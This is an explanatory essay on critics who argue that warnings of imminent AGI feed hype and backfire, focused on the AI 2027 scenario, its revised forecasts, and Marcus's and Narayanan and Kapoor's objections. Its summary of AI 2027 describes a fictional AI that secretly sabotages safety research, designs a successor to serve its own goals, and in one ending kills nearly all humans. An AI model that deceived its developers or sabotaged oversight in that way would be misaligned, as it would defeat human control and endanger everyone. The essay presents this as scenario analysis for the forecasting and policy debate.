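# The argument that warnings of imminent AGI feed AI hype and backfire

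## Short AGI timelines, the AI 2027 scenario and how its forecast has fared

Some AI researchers and forecasters warn that machines able to do almost any intellectual work may arrive within a few years, and that nobody is ready for them. Critics reply that these warnings do harm. They argue that talk of imminent human-level AI is free advertising for the companies it is meant to restrain, leads governments into bad policy and draws attention away from the damage AI does now. They also say that the people who issue the warnings will lose credibility once the predicted dates pass.

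Three statements of that view appeared in 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for neural networks, wrote against the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" with Sayash Kapoor, with whom he had written the book *AI Snake Oil*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the book *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute.

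Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column on the scenario's launch, called it "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". This vagueness makes it hard to compare predicted dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets a high bar, defining AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks.

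"Timelines" are people's expectations of how long these milestones will take, and someone with short timelines expects AGI within a few years. Even careful people may be forecasting different events. In a post on the latest forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed six (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*), including the first system with a given ability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death.

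### What happens in the scenario

Five people wrote *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who worked on the computing and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

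AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI systems to do the research for the next one. This process, called recursive self-improvement, makes AI progress accelerate.

| System | Date in the scenario | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, against humans working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | In use by early 2026 | Writes code and helps with AI research; poor at long, unfamiliar tasks | 1.5 times |
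| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches top human experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best human | 4 times, then 10 times by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | A single copy does AI research better than any human | About 50 times |

In AI 2027, a progress multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would make in a week and a half without AI help. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. AI 2027 also allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 top coders working at thirty times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast.

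Meanwhile China steals Agent-2, which leaves China's leading company about two months behind OpenBrain by the autumn. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It appears to be sabotaging safety research and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. Someone leaks the staff's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to carry on.

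The story splits here into two endings, which Lifland described in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and the misaligned AIs build successors that share their goals. Robots build more robots through 2028, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal that looks like peace, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI and ends up with systems that do what people want, though nobody could have been confident of that beforehand. Lifland said he and his co-authors had tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on a few months being enough, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

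Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that they had "no desire to hype AI" but found it strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. They said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that neither ending was a recommendation, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that another motive was that a story reaches a wide audience and makes the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. The team therefore wanted the scenario to be widely read, and critics complain partly about how widely it was read.

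### The dates in the story and the dates its authors expected

AI 2027 is named for its authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. Their median, the date by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, was different. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the full automation of coding, for example, gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% only by October 2070.

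When the authors began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the story's dates anyway. They all still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had been revising their AGI forecasts for years, mostly towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was around 2060 in 2021. During 2025 they moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo wrote that November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and by January 2026 his median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Newspapers reported the change, and Marcus counted it against the scenario.

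The AI Futures Project thought much of the coverage was wrong, and its January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some reporters wrote as if the authors had been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Others mistook the default settings on the group's forecasting website, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years and Lifland's by about four, which are still large revisions in nine months. The group also conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and readers of a website called *AI 2027* could understandably have missed them.

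In April 2026 the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo changed his median for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said the main reason was that the length of coding task AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed. They had estimated that it doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

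A smaller step followed in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They had added a new method, which is simple enough to do by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and suppose that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2, the doubling time of *u* − 1 at five months, and the value needed for an automated coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. (The full model also lets the trend steepen as AI speeds up AI research.)

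The weak point is the starting value for the speed-up. Kokotajlo chose 2, a judgement between two estimates. A survey of Anthropic's own staff put the speed-up at about 4, while METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and considered that too low.

### How the predictions compare with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average rested mainly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's plot, was only 17% of what was predicted. The objection is fair, but the reply on the same page was that the leading companies' revenue, a sign of real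 usefulness, had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

By August the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed what it had got wrong. China had not merged its AI companies into a single national project, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026, and security at the leading American companies was worse than the group had imagined. The group's largest error was expecting people to rank AI much higher among their worries than surveys found.

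Evidence from November changed the assessment of the forecast more than any of this grading did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated from internal data that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

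All of them now think that an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that an AI able to replace the researchers would arrive before 2029.

The estimate came from outside the AI Futures Project, which makes it more credible, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The forecast is also not very stable if one report can bring it forward by a year or more. So far the scenario has neither failed nor come true, and its boldest predictions are about 2027, which has not started.

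### AI in December 2026 and the disagreement that remains

AI systems have meanwhile settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026).

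Most forecasters did not expect this kind of progress so soon. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records on general questions) and the public were furthest off, always underestimating progress. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. For 2025 alone, however, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported that forecasters had overestimated progress, though not by enough to justify much change of mind.

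Accurate benchmark forecasts are not enough to predict when AGI will come, because people disagree about what benchmarks measure. As Epoch AI pointed out, someone may expect scores to climb quickly and still think AGI is far off, because they think the scores are weak evidence of human-level ability.

Readers of METR's report disagree about the same gap. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli accepted that AI was speeding up AI research, but argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that this isn't evidence about the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. That step may depend on data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. Mowshowitz thought an automated AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

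Opinion has shifted towards earlier dates, but forecasters still disagree. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off a runaway acceleration of AI research within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that the situation calls for a serious plan.

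### Four claims about the warnings

The critics make four separate claims. The hype claim is that warnings of imminent AGI act as advertising and bring AI companies money and power. The policy claim is that measures adopted out of fear of superintelligence make other AI risks worse. Narayanan and Kapoor press this claim hardest because they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly. The credibility claim is that missed dates will discredit those who warned, so people will ignore later warnings. The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now.

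These claims could be true or false regardless of when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the warnings may still have helped AI companies raise money in 2025, a law passed out of fear may still have left hospitals and power grids easier to attack, and newspapers may still have neglected people denied benefits by faulty software. If AGI is fifty years away, the warnings would be mistaken, but they might have scared investors away, led to safety tests that catch ordinary failures, or made the public more curious about present harms too.

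The credibility claim depends most on timing, because it requires a predicted date to pass without AGI. A near miss might be enough. A forecaster whom everyone associates with 2027 could lose the audience by 2029, even if AGI arrived in 2030. But if AGI stayed far away, the public could still forgive a forecaster who had given a wide range and published every revision.

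## Gary Marcus: warnings of imminent AGI help the companies they are meant to slow

Gary Marcus agrees with *AI 2027* that AI is dangerous and that governments have done too little about it. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a post from May 2025, he praised its attempt to frighten people into action, because the United States had passed almost no laws on AI risk. He doubted that AGI would come within three years, but he couldn't promise that it wouldn't come within ten, and he thought the world would still be unready then unless people began to act.

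He had two complaints: that the scenario was poor forecasting, and that publishing it would speed up the race its authors wanted to slow.

### The scenario as a forecast

Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and the novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify its literary techniques. When the story reaches Agent-3, for example, it describes a briefing for the president instead of explaining how anyone built the system. Extra detail makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely to be true, and Marcus compared this effect to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who read a description of a woman called Linda tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

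He also objected that the scenario doesn't explain how each agent leads to the next. Agent-2 improves by training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Agent-3 gains "neuralese", a way of thinking that carries more information than written text. Agent-4 makes "algorithmic strides" that the scenario never describes. Marcus considered this no better than the positronic brain in *Star Trek*. He thought forecasters should also have accounted for the field's long record of delivering late, as with the driverless cars that people in 2012 expected everywhere by 2017.

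Marcus's complaint about mechanism is too demanding in one respect. AI 2027 does give a general mechanism, in which each system does the research that produces the next, and nobody can describe discoveries before they are made. His point about synthetic data was stronger. A computer can generate maths problems and check the answers, but it can't check a prediction of what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. AI's most impressive progress since then has been in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Forecasters still disagree about how far such gains will spread to other fields.

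### Eight steps at 5% each

To show how unlikely the story was, Marcus imagined that it depended on eight conditions, including reliable agents, neuralese, particular political choices, particular motives in the machines and humans giving up without a fight. He gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous, and assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that an asteroid was far more likely to hit him.

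The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 5% for the first, then 80% for each later step if the earlier ones have happened | 1% |

Marcus gave no evidence for the 5%. The assumption that the steps are independent matters as much, as the last row shows. Steps are independent if the success of one doesn't change the chance of the others. In AI 2027 they are not independent. Once a company has an AI that is excellent at AI research, a better form of memory becomes much more likely, because the AI can work on it. The right method is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step *given* the ones before it. Keeping Marcus's 5% for the first step and giving each later one 80% makes the result nearly 270 million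 times larger.

Even a better version of the calculation would only give the odds of one detailed story. AGI could arrive soon by many routes that nobody has written down, and it could arrive without killing anyone. Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, then filled in details they knew were unlikely. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

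Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project accept part of Marcus's reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. The AI Futures Project gave one reason in its reply to critics. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an independent 30% chance, none of them belongs in a story made of likely events, yet there is a 66% chance that at least one happens and delays AI. A reader who treats the story as a timetable will therefore expect everything too early. Marcus had found the same gap between story and forecast in the scenario's appendix, where only one of three forecasts gave superhuman coding even odds of arriving by 2027.

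### How a warning could speed up the race

In the second half of his post, Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI feed hype. AI companies need huge amounts of money, and investors supply it more readily if they believe AGI is close. Outsiders who publish a gripping story in which AGI is close therefore do the companies' marketing for them and distract from the technology's weaknesses. He adds that the plot centers on conflict between the United States and China, which heightens the fears of hawks in both countries, who then want to give more money and power to whoever is racing fastest and less to AI safety work. The story also makes superintelligence seem inevitable and today's companies seem like the only ones able to build it.

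Marcus thought this was already distorting policy. Governments were planning export controls, even though he expected China to catch up anyway, instead of funding research into AI that is easier to control. He preferred the international AI safety laboratory he had first proposed in 2017, modelled on the physics centre CERN.

Marcus wants the public alarmed enough to demand laws, but any warning that reaches legislators will also reach investors. He deals with this by warning about AI without saying that AGI is near. People who believe AGI is near can't do the same without leaving out the most urgent part of what they think.

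Neither AI 2027 nor the AI Futures Project's reply to critics really answers Marcus's charge. A footnote in the scenario denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the story does not come true, but Marcus was complaining about the scenario's effect, not the motives behind it. The reply discusses China's prospects, bottlenecks and humanoid robots, but does not address his charge about the race.

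Daniel Kokotajlo presented a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and check each other's data centres. This is much closer to the cooperation Marcus wanted, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors give anything like it only a 5–20% chance.

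### From the postponement to the Pentagon

In November 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back to "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, announced that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That is barely accurate, since a median around 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then. Early in 2026, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, whereas Marcus had ruled out 2027 altogether. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again.

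In the same post, Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods" (Marcus's phrase). Krishnan's own comment, quoted in Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), was the milder "timelines keep expanding". Marcus concluded that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy on a myth.

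Marcus went further in early 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to his *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected those limits and signed a weaker contract with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Marcus blamed this partly on people who had spent years announcing that language models were about to change the world. He suggested that Hegseth wanted the technology so badly because they had told the government how much depended on it. As a result, Marcus argued, armies were using unreliable AI in war.

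This link is a guess, which Marcus hedged with "perhaps in part". A defence department could want software that sorts intelligence or guides drones, and resent a supplier that tells it what it may do, without believing in superintelligence. Marcus cites no statement from Hegseth or his staff attributing the decision to a warning about AGI.

The essay also makes the credibility claim. Marcus feared that the people warning of AGI would end up like the boy who cried wolf, and that nobody would listen when AGI really came.

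### The Coxon thread and the question of sincerity

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had also worked at OpenAI for more than two years, wrote online that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often sounded calmer in public than in private. He then told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years.

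Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him up. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted that the fear was real. He found it terrifying that people could hold such beliefs and keep building the technology. But he did not accept that they were right, arguing that knowing how to train AI does not make someone an expert on war or extinction. He also repeated the hype claim in its strongest form, saying that whenever "doomers" say AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more.

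Hubinger's statement is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the danger as a sales pitch. But it doesn't weaken Marcus's argument, because a sincere warning can bring in as much money as a cynical one.

### Have the warnings enriched AI companies?

The best evidence for Marcus's argument predates AI 2027. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. In February 2023 Altman posted a comment, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he gave specific details. Sam Alton adds in *The end is nigh*, an article in *The Spectator*, that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their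 first funder.

Documents from OpenAI's early years fit his account. In May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The founders also feared each other. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

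Fear of AI helped create at least one of the companies now racing to build it. But it did so by persuading a few founders that they had better get there first, which is different from advertising to investors. The events of 2015 can't show that a scenario published in 2025, when those companies were already famous, brought them more money.

A simpler explanation for recent investment is that investors can see sales and better products for themselves, without warnings that the products may kill people. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's revenue was growing about threefold a year. He said Anthropic's was growing so quickly that a naive extrapolation would take it to $10 trillion in two years, though he did not expect that to happen.

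Revenue can't explain every AI company's valuation. The AI Futures Project itself pointed out in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, founded by Sutskever, was worth $30 billion and had never made a product. Its investors were plainly paying for a promise, but that promise came from the company. The hype claim holds only if outside warnings made such promises more persuasive. Marcus doesn't estimate how much more, or give an example of an investor who put money in because of a warning. His claim is plausible, but he states it with far more confidence than his evidence allows.

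The evidence about governments is mixed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* notes that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 while discussing the arms race with China. Vance is the kind of reader Marcus was worried about. Yet officials who think AI is powerful may also restrain it. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently out of concern about hacking, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Kokotajlo found some hope in the administration's fights with Anthropic. In AI 2027 the leading company captures the government, but he told 80,000 Hours that the real government had been more willing to stand up to AI companies than he expected, "for better or for worse".

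### Have missed dates cost the forecasters their audience?

The late-2025 revision was a small test of the credibility claim, and the early reactions supported Marcus. Krishnan complained, newspapers reported that an expert had pushed back the date for the end of the world, and an OpenAI employee known as Roon replied to Kokotajlo's announcement with "bro what". The scenario's name made this worse. Lifland told AXRP that it had led people to focus on the date more than he and his co-authors had expected.

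Less than a year later, warnings of this kind were drawing more attention than ever. Hubinger's post had 37 million views within days. In *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026), Al Jazeera reported that António Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks. A week later the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

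This counts against the idea that one embarrassing revision makes people stop listening. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a real failure, because the date in the title has not yet passed without AGI. AI had also improved a great deal in the meantime, the loudest new warnings came from company employees and not from the AI 2027 team, and the politicians may have had other reasons to act.

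Weather forecasters have a longer record of false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. Later work casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Residents did not know how often their local warnings were false, and the true rate did not predict whether they took shelter. The comparison with AI is loose, because people in tornado country can learn from many warnings, while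 the first arrival of AGI would be a single event.

One of Marcus's own examples is awkward for the credibility claim. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman AI at everything digital by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complained that journalists kept reporting such forecasts without mentioning the earlier misses. If he is right, a famous person can be wrong for years and keep an audience, though forecasters with less money and fame may not be able to.

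### How Marcus's own predictions have fared

Sceptics can lose credibility too. In May 2025 Marcus wrongly expected AI agents that help with AI research to remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. Eighteen months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except at menial work such as autocomplete for coding, a judgement he reprinted in his essay about the Pentagon. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In the same passage, he listed a dozen or so weaknesses, including invented facts, poor planning and an inability to follow the rules of chess, and called it beyond belief that all of them would be solved within two to three years. That forecast is safer because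 it fails only if every weakness is solved, and its deadline has not arrived. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that every barrier anyone has named in such lists has fallen within a couple of years. He thought the strongest remaining candidate was AI's need for far more data than people need.

At the end of 2024 Marcus also made a bet, at odds of 10 to 1, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, but others would take an exceptional person, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero".

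Marcus was grading his own test, and his score of zero now looks too low. One task is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released a month after Marcus's post, included a version in that form. The task asks for arbitrary proofs from the published literature, so a judge might want more than this one example, but zero is hard to defend. Brundage still needs eight tasks to be completed, with about a year to go, and the tasks that call for prize-winning books and screenplays will depend on the judges' taste.

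## Narayanan and Kapoor: policies built for superintelligence can make ordinary AI risks worse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AGI will arrive suddenly. Unlike Marcus, who worries about who profits from fear of superintelligence, they worry about the laws it will produce. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, measures meant to contain a superintelligence will leave people more exposed to cyberattacks and to a few overly powerful companies.

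### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the world in a similar way, over decades and with people in control. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will decide its own future.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the steps between a laboratory discovery and a change in the economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, and individuals and firms decide whether to use them. Use then spreads through society as organisations, laws and habits change, a process economists call diffusion. Each step can only happen so fast, so a sudden advance in methods does not change the economy suddenly.

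Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by electrifying existing plants. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently.

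Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of the same slowness in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which couldn't help doctors catch cases they hadn't yet noticed.

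The AI 2027 team replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that this evidence came from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure counts users without measuring how much they use ChatGPT, the same weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in the 40% figure.

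The team's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that their scenario needs fast adoption only in AI companies, government and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled users of AI and face little regulation, so even if hospitals took decades to adopt it, that would not delay an acceleration of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, however fast the laboratories move. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a system could be dangerous before it leaves its developer's data centre.

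### Test scores and hype

Narayanan and Kapoor trace much of the hype about sudden economic change to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. GPT-4, for example, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and very little of lawyers' daily work. It is harder for a computer to mark a legal strategy than to check whether someone filed a request under the right area of law, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that would transform a profession if AI could do it.

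Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts have the same problem. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they ask about exams. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance of happening by 2040. Someone who saw only the headline would think the forecasters had predicted something much bigger.

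This charge is milder than Marcus's because it doesn't accuse anyone of advertising. It also explains how scores can rise quickly while most workplaces change slowly. It is less useful against AI's recent mathematical proofs, which answered questions mathematicians were already asking.

### Why containing AI could make it more dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a defence against one AI danger can make another worse. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the fewer organisations that can build one the better, because a government can monitor a handful of companies. But concentrated power is part of the problem if the danger is people using AI against other people, through terrorism, cyberwar or business practices that deepen inequality. In that case, defenders also need access to good AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise between the two defences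 is likely to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models. They doubt it is feasible because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive.

If nonproliferation did work, a few companies would supply everyone. A flaw in one model would then be a flaw in every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a single point of failure. A country that relied on restricting access to AI would also be badly prepared if someone leaked or stole a model.

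Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work without that information, and they also work against human fraudsters.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two further arguments about how governments should decide when experts disagree. The first is that the probabilities people quote for an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable records or models for an AI catastrophe. The second argument is that a liberal democracy can't legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They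 count belief in uncontrollable superintelligence among these.

What they want instead is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They think many measures would help whoever is right about superintelligence:

- protecting the free press and fair labour markets
- funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government
- requiring developers to be open about high-stakes systems and to report incidents
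- protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers
- building early-warning systems and helping defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI

They also favour competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course.

After that admission, it is hard to do without an estimate of how likely superintelligence is. Suppose its probability is *p*, and nonproliferation prevents a loss of *B* if superintelligence is coming and does harm *C* if it isn't. Nonproliferation is worth having when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. That requires a probability of about 1% if *B* is a hundred times *C*, and more than 50% if they are equal. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody knows *B* or *C* either, and that nonproliferation might make a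 catastrophe more likely. That is a fair objection to the calculation, but the same uncertainty is equally a reason to hesitate before releasing powerful open models, which nobody can recall.

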